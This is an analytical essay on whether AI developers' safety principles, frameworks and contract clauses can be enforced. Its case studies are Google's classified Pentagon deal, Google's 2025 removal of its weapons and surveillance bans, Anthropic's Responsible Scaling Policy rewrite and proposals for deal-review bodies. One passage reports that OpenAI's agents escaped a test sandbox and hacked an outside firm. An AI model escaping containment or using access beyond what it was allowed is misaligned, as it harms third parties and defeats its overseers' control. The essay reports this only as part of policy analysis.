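# Can AI Developers' Safety Principles Be Enforced? What Happens When Staff Say a Deal Breaches Them

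## What AI companies promise and what makes a promise enforceable

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish statements of what they will and will not do with it. Some commit the company to testing new models for dangerous abilities before release. Others rule out sales for certain weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Most are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law or contract obliges the company to keep them. Whether they constrain the company becomes a practical question when it signs a deal that some of its own staff argue breaks them. Google faced that argument in 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) use its Gemini models on classified networks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had faced dissent over a similar deal about two months earlier.

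A promise is enforceable when someone other than the party that made it can establish a breach and obtain a remedy. This has little to do with sincerity. A company can keep a promise for years because it wants to, even if no one could enforce it, and it can break an enforceable promise and pay the fine.

### The kinds of promise

AI principles are a company's general statement of what it will and will not do with AI. The company writes, publishes and edits them. Google published its principles in 2018 and removed their explicit bans on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

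A frontier safety framework is a narrower and more technical document. It is a company's published plan for testing its most capable models and limiting severe risks from them, such as help with biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores grade what a company has committed to on paper, and its practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculate that a company that copied each of its peers' best practices would score 54%.

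Companies also make joint commitments to governments. In July 2023, seven of them, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed eight principles at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says the companies intended the pledges to last until there was regulation on substantially the same issues. Around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations committed to publishing safety frameworks. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), labels these "voluntary commitments".

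Individuals make pledges too. In 2018 Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind made the same pledge that year, according to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an account by Turner, a research scientist who left the laboratory in June 2026. Turner argues that a signatory whose employer sells unrestricted AI to a military has three honest options: explain how staying fits the pledge, renounce it, or resign. This is a moral argument, since the pledge is not a contract and nobody can sue a signatory for staying.

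Contract terms are different because another party can enforce them. When Google bought DeepMind from its founders in 2014, the acquisition agreement ruled out military and intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, according to Hassabis, whom Turner quotes. The sellers are the natural people to enforce such a term, but the best known of them, Hassabis, now works for Google.

Statutory duties bind a company whether or not it has promised anything. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, combines a statutory duty with a company's own commitments. It requires the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. Developers that fail to do so face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

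### Five tests of enforceability

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualify their most important steps, including pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that says it may consider a pause cannot breach that promise, whatever it does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a reason for this flexibility, which is that the technology is uncertain and a rigid rule written today may be a bad rule next year. Wording that looks firm can also be disputed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied any violation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said the safeguards applied only where a model could also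 operate independently for long periods, and that it called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous".

Outside checks on whether AI companies follow their safety frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audit exists, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Legal powers to demand information also have limits. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked an outside firm. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the company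 had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

Whether a promise can be enforced depends partly on who has standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Someone may have proof of a breach but nowhere to take it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, finds that under AI companies' voluntary commitments, there is no forum where the companies must justify their safety decisions.

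When a promise is broken, a court may award money, impose a penalty or order the conduct to stop, and a party to a contract may be able to end it. The timing of a remedy matters as much as its size, because compensation awarded two years after a military operation comes too late to stop it.

A company that can change the text of a promise on its own can escape an inconvenient one by editing it before acting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Some revision is healthy in a field that moves this fast, but Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons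 for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is adapting its promises or retreating from them.

### One sentence in four places

How much the promise "our AI will not be used in weapons that choose targets without human control" restricts a company depends on how its words are defined. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If a language model on a distant server ranks possible targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds, it is unclear whether the officer has exercised control or whether the model is "in" a weapon. Large language models are currently too big and slow to run on board a drone, so the company can hardly break its promise if "in weapons" means "on board", but it could easily do so if the phrase covers any step in the chain that leads to a strike.

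If the sentence appears in a blog post instead, the company chose the words, defined none of them and can delete them tomorrow, and readers have no contract with it. The best legal basis for enforcement is consumer protection. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary" (2023)*, a legal commentary on the White House pledges, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, even one made only in a blog post. The FTC has acted against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy codes. Some vagueness is not a complete defence, because the FTC judges the overall impression on an ordinary consumer. US states have nearly identical powers. This legal theory fits a promise about product testing better than a promise about weapons, because it requires a misled consumer.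 A company that removes the sentence before signing the deal also has a fair argument that it misled nobody.

An internal policy can state the promise more precisely, since reviewers need something they can apply to a proposed sale. A manager may also stop a deal by citing the policy. But outsiders may not know that the policy exists, and if management grants an exception, anyone who objects can appeal only to management.

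When a company moves a safety principle from a blog post into a customer contract, what was the company's promise to the public becomes the customer's promise to the company. The company, which the public thinks of as the bound party, gains the right to enforce the promise, but it may not want to sue a large customer. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) stresses that such agreements bind only their signatories, so the staff who pressed for the clause cannot sue in the company's place. Under ordinary US procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute typically has to keep performing and seek relief later, usually in money. Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts law, thinks technical controls may prevent uses that the clause cannot, since a filter that the company runs on its own servers can block a use before it happens. The clause's wording also matters. Google's agreement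 with the Pentagon states that its AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and legal experts read that as imposing no obligation.

A statute would do best on most of the tests. Lawmakers can define the terms, give a public official the power to investigate and sue, and set penalties, and a company cannot repeal the statute. For this particular promise, such a statute remains largely hypothetical in the United States. Existing law leaves significant gaps on autonomous weapons, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision binds nobody until Congress enacts it, and it concerns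 the use of force, not suppliers' promises.

| Test | Blog post | Internal policy | Customer contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite enough to breach? | Seldom; key terms stay undefined | Possibly, if reviewers have criteria to apply | Yes, if the parties define terms and write "shall not" | Usually; courts settle the doubtful cases |
| Who can discover a breach? | Journalists and outsiders, mostly through leaks | Management, and staff who can see the deal | The customer; the company only if it can monitor use | An official with subpoena power, with help from insiders |
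| Who has standing? | Consumer-protection authorities, if the post misled consumers | Nobody outside the company | The company and the customer | Whoever the law names, often an attorney general |
| What remedy follows? | An order or settlement over misleading claims | Whatever management decides | Money or termination, usually after the use | Penalties and court orders |
| Can the promisor change the text alone? | Yes | Yes, and without telling the public | No, but company and customer can change it together | No |

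Under SB 53, the state enforces a safety framework that the company writes and may rewrite. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summed up the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies normally put a promise not to arm a particular customer in their AI principles, not in the safety framework, so SB 53 probably does not cover it.

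### Why deals are hard to check

The Midas Project could build its case against OpenAI by comparing two public documents, the framework and the safety report for the new model. Anyone who suspects that a deal breaches a company's principles can usually read the principles but not the agreement. OpenAI published excerpts of its Pentagon agreement, but didn't say what type of contract it was. Tillipman argues that nobody can assess whether the company's red lines, the uses it says it will refuse whatever the benefits, are enforceable without knowing the contract type.

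Once the contract starts, the customer controls how the model is used. On a classified network, the developer may see little of what officers ask it to do. Officers may also use the model through another contractor's product, under a separate agreement with its own restrictions, so the developer's contract with the government does not fully determine how the military uses it.

Staff know what the models can do, and some hear about negotiations before the press does, but they may know little about the final deal. Turner, who had spent months trying to prevent Google's deal, learned of the signing from a group chat and writes that Google never announced it internally. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that many colleagues still did not know about the contract after the press had reported it. Management can therefore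 answer an objection by citing terms the objectors have not read, leaving them no good way to tell whether the answer is true.

### Legal enforcement and pressure

Companies sometimes keep promises that fail all five tests, because breaking them would harm the company. In 2018 Google let its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, lapse after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. In March 2026 OpenAI added a restriction on domestic surveillance to its Pentagon agreement within days of announcing the deal. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash rather than formal legal review. The backlash included a user boycott and an open letter from staff at OpenAI and Google.

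People who apply this kind of pressure don't need the standing or proof of breach that a lawsuit would require, and they can object to conduct that broke no promise. But the company decides whether to give way. Google did not give way in 2026, when an open letter against its Pentagon deal drew close to 600 signatures and later around a thousand. Competition works against this pressure, because a company that keeps a costly promise can lose business to one that never made it.

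Voluntary commitments can gain legal force indirectly. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that they can become industry best practice, which courts can use to judge whether a company was negligent. That is plausible for model testing, but the common practice among military suppliers is now to allow broad use rather than restrict it. By May 2026, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted some version of "any lawful use", a standard that lets the government use the AI for whatever the law permits, and only Anthropic had refused.

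## How a principle's wording and revision decide whether a deal breaches it

Whether a company breaks its principles by accepting "any lawful use" depends on what those principles say on the day it signs. Google signed its Pentagon deal in April 2026, more than a year after it deleted the two prohibitions that its staff would most naturally have quoted against the deal.

### What Google deleted

In June 2018, after the staff revolt over Project Maven, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai announced seven objectives for AI and four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy". Google described the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions. Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The wording drew criticism the same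 day, when Kelleher (2018) covered the announcement under the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. A PDF edition of the 2018 text, Google's *AI Principles*, ends the list of excluded applications with a warning that "this list may evolve".

In February 2025 Google replaced the whole text of its *AI Principles*. The new edition has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and no list of excluded applications.

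| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy weapons, or anything else with a "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or helping directly to injure them | No equivalent |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent |
| International law and human rights | Google will not design or deploy technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of either | Google will use "appropriate" oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with those principles, and with user goals and social responsibility |
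| Benefits and risks | Google will proceed where it believes the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks | Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |

The last row has hardly changed. Google's 2018 principles already weighed benefits against risks, both as a general objective and for technologies with a material risk of harm. In 2025 Google removed the categories it had ruled out regardless of benefit.

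A prohibition rules out a use regardless of its benefits. If a reviewer can show that a proposed product counts as a weapon under the 2018 text, the principle forbids the deal, however much the customer will pay and however good its cause. Under a weighing test, the same fact is one of several points against the deal, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

### The same deal under both texts

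Suppose a company sells a military the right to use a general-purpose language model on a classified network for any lawful purpose, and an employee complains that the sale breaches the company's principles.

Under the 2018 weapons clause, the employee has to show that injury is the technology's "principal purpose or implementation". Purpose is a weak ground because the company built the model to do almost anything. "Implementation" is more promising because it can refer to what the customer does with the model. If officers connect the model to a system that picks targets, that system would plausibly "directly facilitate injury". But the employee would need evidence from a network that few of the company's staff can see. The company could also reply that the military deployed the targeting system, or that targeting is a tiny share of the model's work and so is not "principal". The 2018 text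 doesn't settle either point. It does list whether Google is supplying general-purpose tools or custom solutions as a factor to consider, which helps the company because the model is general-purpose.

The employee could argue from the contract instead, which requires no secret evidence. A company that promises never to deploy a certain technology, and then sells a model with no restriction on that use, has given up its means of keeping the promise. But this shows only that the company was careless about a future breach, and the company can reply that the breach hasn't happened.

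The surveillance clause gives the employee the best case. In a contract with the Pentagon, "lawful" most naturally means lawful under the law that binds the Pentagon. The 2018 clause instead relied on internationally accepted norms, and a government can conduct surveillance that its own law permits but those norms do not. An any-lawful-use contract therefore allows something that the 2018 principles excluded. The employee would still have to identify the norm and show that it is internationally accepted, which governments would dispute.

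So the complaint under the 2018 text is arguable, and the company would at least have to explain why its own prohibitions don't apply.

Under the 2025 text, the employee has to show that the likely benefits do not substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. That requires a list of benefits, a list of risks, a way to compare them and a definition of "substantially", and Google has published none of these. Google has also already counted national security as a benefit. In Google's *Responsible AI*, the February 2025 post that announced the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote that companies and governments should together create AI that "supports national security". They added that Google would consider whether a project needs bespoke research or relies on general-purpose, widely available technology. Even an employee who obtained the company's assessment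 and disagreed with every line of it would have shown only that Google judged poorly, not that it breached the principle.

One kind of breach can still be proved, a failure to do the weighing at all. In the post, Google promised that it would always carefully assess specific work. Turner doubts that anyone can do this for an any-lawful-use contract, because the company doesn't know what the uses will be. Google could answer that every seller of general-purpose tools weighs likely uses without knowing the actual ones. That is a fair answer for office software, but a weaker one when the customer's work includes killing people and its use of the product is secret.

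### Have the principles changed?

The February 2025 post does not mention that the prohibitions are gone. It argues for new principles because AI has become a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones, other bodies have since published common standards, and democracies should lead in a global competition. The news agency AFP reported in Fortune (2025) that when it asked about the deleted promises, a spokesperson referred it to the same post. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the change "stark" and predicted a race to the bottom. It warned that militaries already rely on incomplete or faulty data when they use AI in war, which raises the risk to civilians.

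Hassabis denies that anything fundamental has changed. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he told Axios days after the update, adding that benefits "have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm" (Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025)). TIME later asked him whether he had compromised, given that militaries including those of the US and Israel now buy DeepMind's technology (TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He said he didn't think so, and that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google had "updated things", he said, partly because of geopolitical uncertainty. He argued that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and nobody could assume any longer that democratic values would win, so Google needed to work with governments.

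Turner points out that Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the prohibitions, and argues that the two statements cannot both be true. Turner also denies that weighing benefits against harms case by case is a principle. On this view, people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms.

Hassabis's claim is false if it refers to the document that Google calls its AI Principles. In its next responsibility report, Google (2026) described them as principles "which we updated last year". The claim can also be read in a way that makes it true, since the weighing test survived almost word for word and people with constant values can reach new conclusions in a more dangerous world. Turner's definition is probably too narrow, because many moral philosophers would call "act where the benefits clearly exceed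 the harms" a principle. But the company can't use a rule like that to rule out a deal before it knows what the deal is worth, and staff who object to a deal need a rule that excludes it whatever its value.

The argument from danger also covers only part of what Google deleted. It is a reason to reconsider a ban on weapons, but a much weaker one for dropping the surveillance clause, which excluded only surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google could say that the clause had become redundant, because the 2025 post still promises consistency with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but then keeping it would not have restricted Google any further.

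### Two promises Google could not edit alone

By Hassabis's account, which The Verge traces to a 2015 interview with Wired, a term of the 2014 acquisition barred military and intelligence use of any "technology coming out of DeepMind". That wording is far stricter than anything in Google's later principles and would exclude even the military recruitment and search-and-rescue work that Pichai defended in 2018. However, the public mainly has Hassabis's description of the term, and the former Google executive Alan Eustace, another participant, gave a softer account. According to ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*, Eustace indicated that Hassabis accepted the sale on the understanding that the company would take an ethical approach to AI.

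Nobody was likely to enforce the clearest promise in Google's history. If it was a binding part of the contract, the parties could have enforced it, but DeepMind was in no position to sue because Google now owned it. The founders who stayed would have been suing their employer. The outside investors had little reason to try. *DeepMind and Google*, an account of the sale, puts the price at $600 million and the return for Peter Thiel and other early investors at 5,000%. They would also have struggled to show that military use years later had cost them anything. Researchers who joined DeepMind because of the promise weren't parties to the contract, and the parties to a contract can usually agree to drop a term without telling anyone else. Google also merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, so lawyers could argue about which technology still comes "out of DeepMind".

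In 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and Dean signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, which the Future of Life Institute organised. They promised not to "support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. "Support" covers much more than Google's "design or deploy", and the pledge does not require that injury be the technology's principal purpose. Google could not delete this promise when it rewrote its principles, because it doesn't control the pledge's text.

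An employee who argued that the any-lawful-use deal breaches the pledge would have to show that selling a model without a binding ban on autonomous weapons counts as supporting them. A signatory can reply that not prohibiting a use is different from helping with it, and that the Pentagon may never use Gemini that way. Turner thinks the deal appears to violate the pledge, because Google gave up its ability to restrict uses while supplying a military that wants such weapons. Turner's reading of "support" is the better one, but it is still an interpretation, and no body exists to rule on it. Dean later left Google. Turner regards the departure as honouring the pledge, but notes that no public information connects it to the deal.

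### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a useful example because Anthropic publishes every version and anyone can compare them. The policy concerns catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models, so it would not settle a dispute about arms sales.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. It lists capability thresholds, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, and ties each to a standard of protection. If a model needed a higher security standard than Anthropic had in place, Anthropic promised to "pause training" of models at least as capable until it met that standard. An employee could have checked whether Anthropic kept that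 promise.

Under a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". The policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving highly capable models. Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk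 is contained. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, and its own protections fall short of theirs. Version 3.0 does not require a delay when one rival is close behind and careless, which is the situation most people worry about. To prove a breach, an employee would need to know what evidence Anthropic had about other companies' unreleased models. A later edition adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but Anthropic could keep that promise by discussing a pause and deciding against it.

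Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged its own top security standard "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Its central argument was that if careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME it made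 no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Some of this is new knowledge, particularly the findings about testing, but the footnote in version 2.2 had already provided for the point about competitors. Version 3.0 concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic rewrote the rule in advance, under its general power to amend the policy. Its defenders can say that this is more honest than keeping a promise until it becomes inconvenient, while critics can say that a commitment to pause is only worth having if it survives the expectation of competition. I think both are right about what they describe, since Anthropic was candid and the promise is weaker. The rewrite is also weak evidence of how the company treats its other promises, since in the same week it refused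 the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use.

### What a fair revision would need

The best argument for letting companies revise their promises is that some promises turn out to be mistaken. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of model testing every three months. The company found that this pushed its teams to test often rather than well, and it changed the interval to six months. The same policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but Anthropic later concluded that the levels of this ability it had in mind didn't warrant them. Holding a company to such details forever would waste effort that could go into reducing real dangers, and it would encourage other companies to avoid specific promises.

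But a company can describe almost any retreat as learning, so it matters how it makes the change.

The company should publish the old and new wording together, with a reason for each deletion. Anthropic keeps a public log of its versions and offers marked-up comparisons for several minor updates. It lists no comparison for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, though it did publish a long explanation. Google left Pichai's 2018 post online under a note that it had "made updates", but a reader can't learn from that note that the weapons and surveillance bans no longer apply. Small edits belong in the log too. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show its regular-clearance staff the unredacted reports on its models' risks. In the later edition, it promises unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and "minimally-redacted" ones to the rest, which affects which employees can spot a problem.

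Staff and outsiders also need notice of changes while the old text still applies. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to publishing a new version before any changes took effect. Version 3.0 allows publication on the effective date, and Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it came into force. A month's delay would have given people time to object before the changes took effect.

Before a developer weakens a safety promise, someone who doesn't gain from the change should have to approve it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The trust can advise against a change but has no veto under the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of risk reports. Giving it a similar power over amendments would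 be a modest step. Google's published principles contain no amendment procedure.

Finally, after a revision, a principle's old text should still govern complaints that staff have already made and deals already under negotiation. Otherwise a company can answer a complaint by rewriting the principle that staff say it breached. Neither company's published text includes such a rule, and California's legal limits on revising a safety framework don't apply to general AI principles. The rule would not have covered Google's Pentagon deal, because the company had removed its prohibitions more than a year before it signed.

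## How a company reviews a deal before signing

A principle affects a deal only if someone checks the deal against it while the company can still refuse. Companies do this through internal review, and the design of that review matters as much as the wording of the principle. A veto is no use if the sales team never sends reviewers the contract. Even if they see every contract, their review may change nothing if an executive can overrule them in private.

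### Google's reviewers

In December 2018, six months after it published its AI principles, Google described a formal system for reviewing "new projects, products and deals". A responsible innovation team made the first assessment. It included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its applications, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. For each product or deal, reviewers estimated the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes.

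By then, Google had completed more than 100 reviews, and most of the proposals passed. Some teams had to change their plans, including one researching software that recognises speech from video of a speaker. Google also held back a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions, so the process could stop a product that customers would have bought.

Google's undated outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*, sets out the steps. Any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also look through a pipeline of research papers, product ideas and other projects. They identify the relevant principles, analyse the likely benefits and harms, compare the case with earlier decisions, and consult internal experts in areas such as privacy and security. Then they decide whether Google should pursue the application. If the decision might affect several products,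 the council of executives makes it instead.

On paper, reviewers had authority over ordinary products. A large military contract would probably have counted as a hard case and gone to executives, who are also responsible for Google's revenue. The outline does not require review for any kind of contract, and the team asking for advice may be the one that wants the sale. In these accounts, Google named outcomes for products but not for particular customers, so staff could not learn from them how reviewers had judged a given deal.

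Google has since dissolved or rearranged much of this system. In March 2019, it announced the members of an external advisory group meant to complement its internal reviewers. It disbanded the group little more than a week later, after thousands of employees protested the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), Google was still expanding its central team that year. In early 2024, Wired reported that the responsible innovation team had lost its leader and that Google was moving most of its staff to the trust and safety department. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form.

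Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes review forums that centre on launches. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and other experts review applications. A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors makes recommendations about the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence. According to Google's undated page *AI Governance reviews and operations*, a central team also conducts ethical reviews before launch. But a company can sell access to a model it has already launched, and a review triggered by a launch may never examine that sale.

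### The drone-swarm contest

Google evidently still reviews some deals, because one review appears to have ended its part in a weapons project. The Pentagon had offered $100 million in a prize contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, turning spoken words such as "left" into digital instructions. Google entered and advanced, but told the government on 11 February 2026 that it would not continue. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". Records seen by Bloomberg indicate that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

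The review probably caused the withdrawal, but the public doesn't know who did it, whether they decided or only advised, or which principle they applied. The Next Web infers that the reviewers could not approve a direct weapons application. That is plausible, but Google had deleted its ban on weapons a year earlier, so the reviewers must have relied on the weighing test or an unpublished rule. Either way, the case is some evidence for Hassabis's claim that Google still sets a high bar. Resourcing may also have been a real reason.

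The review came late, after Google had submitted a proposal and advanced in the contest. Refusing also cost Google little, since the whole prize fund was worth about 0.04% of the $240 billion order backlog that Pichai cited that spring.

Google gave resourcing as its official reason for withdrawing, so the withdrawal was of little use in later disputes. Staff who argued against the classified Gemini deal in March and April could have cited it as a precedent if they had known about it, but Bloomberg revealed it only on the day Google confirmed the deal.

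### Weighing uses that nobody has specified

In the drone contest, reviewers had a specific product and purpose to assess. Under an any-lawful-use contract, they can still imagine the worst outcome, but they can't readily estimate how likely it is, because that depends on decisions that officers have not yet made and may never report to the company.

A reviewer can infer some of the likely uses. Classified networks handle mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, according to The Next Web, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group. The reviewer therefore cannot treat use in targeting as a remote possibility, but does not know how often officers will use the model that way or with what checks.

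Reviewers can check whether the contract has any binding prohibitions, whether the company can see how the customer uses the model, and whether it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A mistaken approval may do only a few days' harm if the company can detect misuse and stop it within days. If it can do neither, reviewers need far more confidence at the start, because the approval has to be right for the life of the contract. Google's controls in its classified deal are weak. The restrictions on use are advisory, Google cannot see what officers ask the model on an isolated network, and the government can request changes to the safety settings.

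Google can answer that it sold access to a general-purpose model and did not build a weapon. The distinction matters morally, because a company that builds a drone controller intends people to control drones with it. But under a test that weighs benefits against harms, the distinction matters only if selling general-purpose access makes harm less likely or less severe than building a weapon would, and on a classified network it may do neither.

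A review before signing can also miss what happens later in a small account. According to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), Google's cloud staff answered a support request in July 2024 from someone with an Israeli military email address who wanted help making Gemini better at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. A former employee who filed a complaint about it told the newspaper that many of their own projects had gone through Google's ethics review. They called the process "robust", but said "the opposite was true" for Israel and Gaza. Google denies breaching its principles. It says staff gave standard help-desk information to an account that spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. Even if Google is right, reviewers who look only at new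 deals would not have seen the request.

### Whether Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Committee can stop a deal

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given formal powers to a body outside ordinary management, but neither company designed that body to approve customer contracts.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, which reduces their personal stake in revenue. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

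The Trust has no known power to refuse a contract. Its trustees can elect directors who would refuse one, and the board can overrule or replace the chief executive, but this takes time. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic about two days to accept any lawful use of its models. Anthropic's leaders refused, but if they had wanted to accept, the trustees would have had little chance of changing the board in time to stop them. The Trust may have made refusing easier, because executives may feel freer to turn down revenue when they answer to directors chosen by people without shares, though outsiders can't measure this effect.

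OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a power closer to a veto, but over model releases rather than deals. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, the company said the committee would oversee major model launches and could delay them until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. State regulators later made the power to halt releases a condition of OpenAI's restructuring.

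If OpenAI agrees to supply the Pentagon with a model it has already released, the committee has no launch to delay. It would have a better claim to intervene if OpenAI altered the model for a classified network, for instance by removing safeguards, because that would resemble a new release. But the committee's task is to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and its published powers do not clearly cover whether a customer's plans cross the company's red lines. The full board of either company could stop a deal, as any company's board could.

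### Turner's proposed review body

Turner designed a body specifically to review deals. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* is the generic version of a proposal that Turner put to senior Google staff in spring 2026. Google did not adopt the proposal before signing. Reviewers would check government contracts against two standards. One requires appropriate human control over each decision to use force. The other forbids using AI to profile people from bulk data unless investigators have already identified them individually, based on particular facts.

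Seven senior staff would sit on the body. At least four would come from AI research, two from the teams that serve government customers (Turner describes these as the cloud division's seats), and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as a specialist in the law of armed conflict. The cloud members would withdraw only from reviews of their own teams' deals. The sales side would be represented, but the other members could outvote it five to two.

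Members of the review body would see the full terms of every contract within their remit. Two or three would hold top-secret clearance and write unclassified summaries for the rest. Nobody could cite secrecy to withhold a contract's existence, general category, agency or stated purpose from the body. If a customer demanded the right to any lawful use, the company would require the legal memoranda that justify the intended uses. This would partly solve the problem of unspecified uses, because the company would see the customer's legal reasoning before signing.

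A deal that plausibly touched either standard would go through these steps:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Review before signing | Review body | Ten business days from receipt of complete documents |
| Extension | Review body, by written hold | Up to ten more business days |
| Report of a finding that the deal does not comply | Review body | Two business days |
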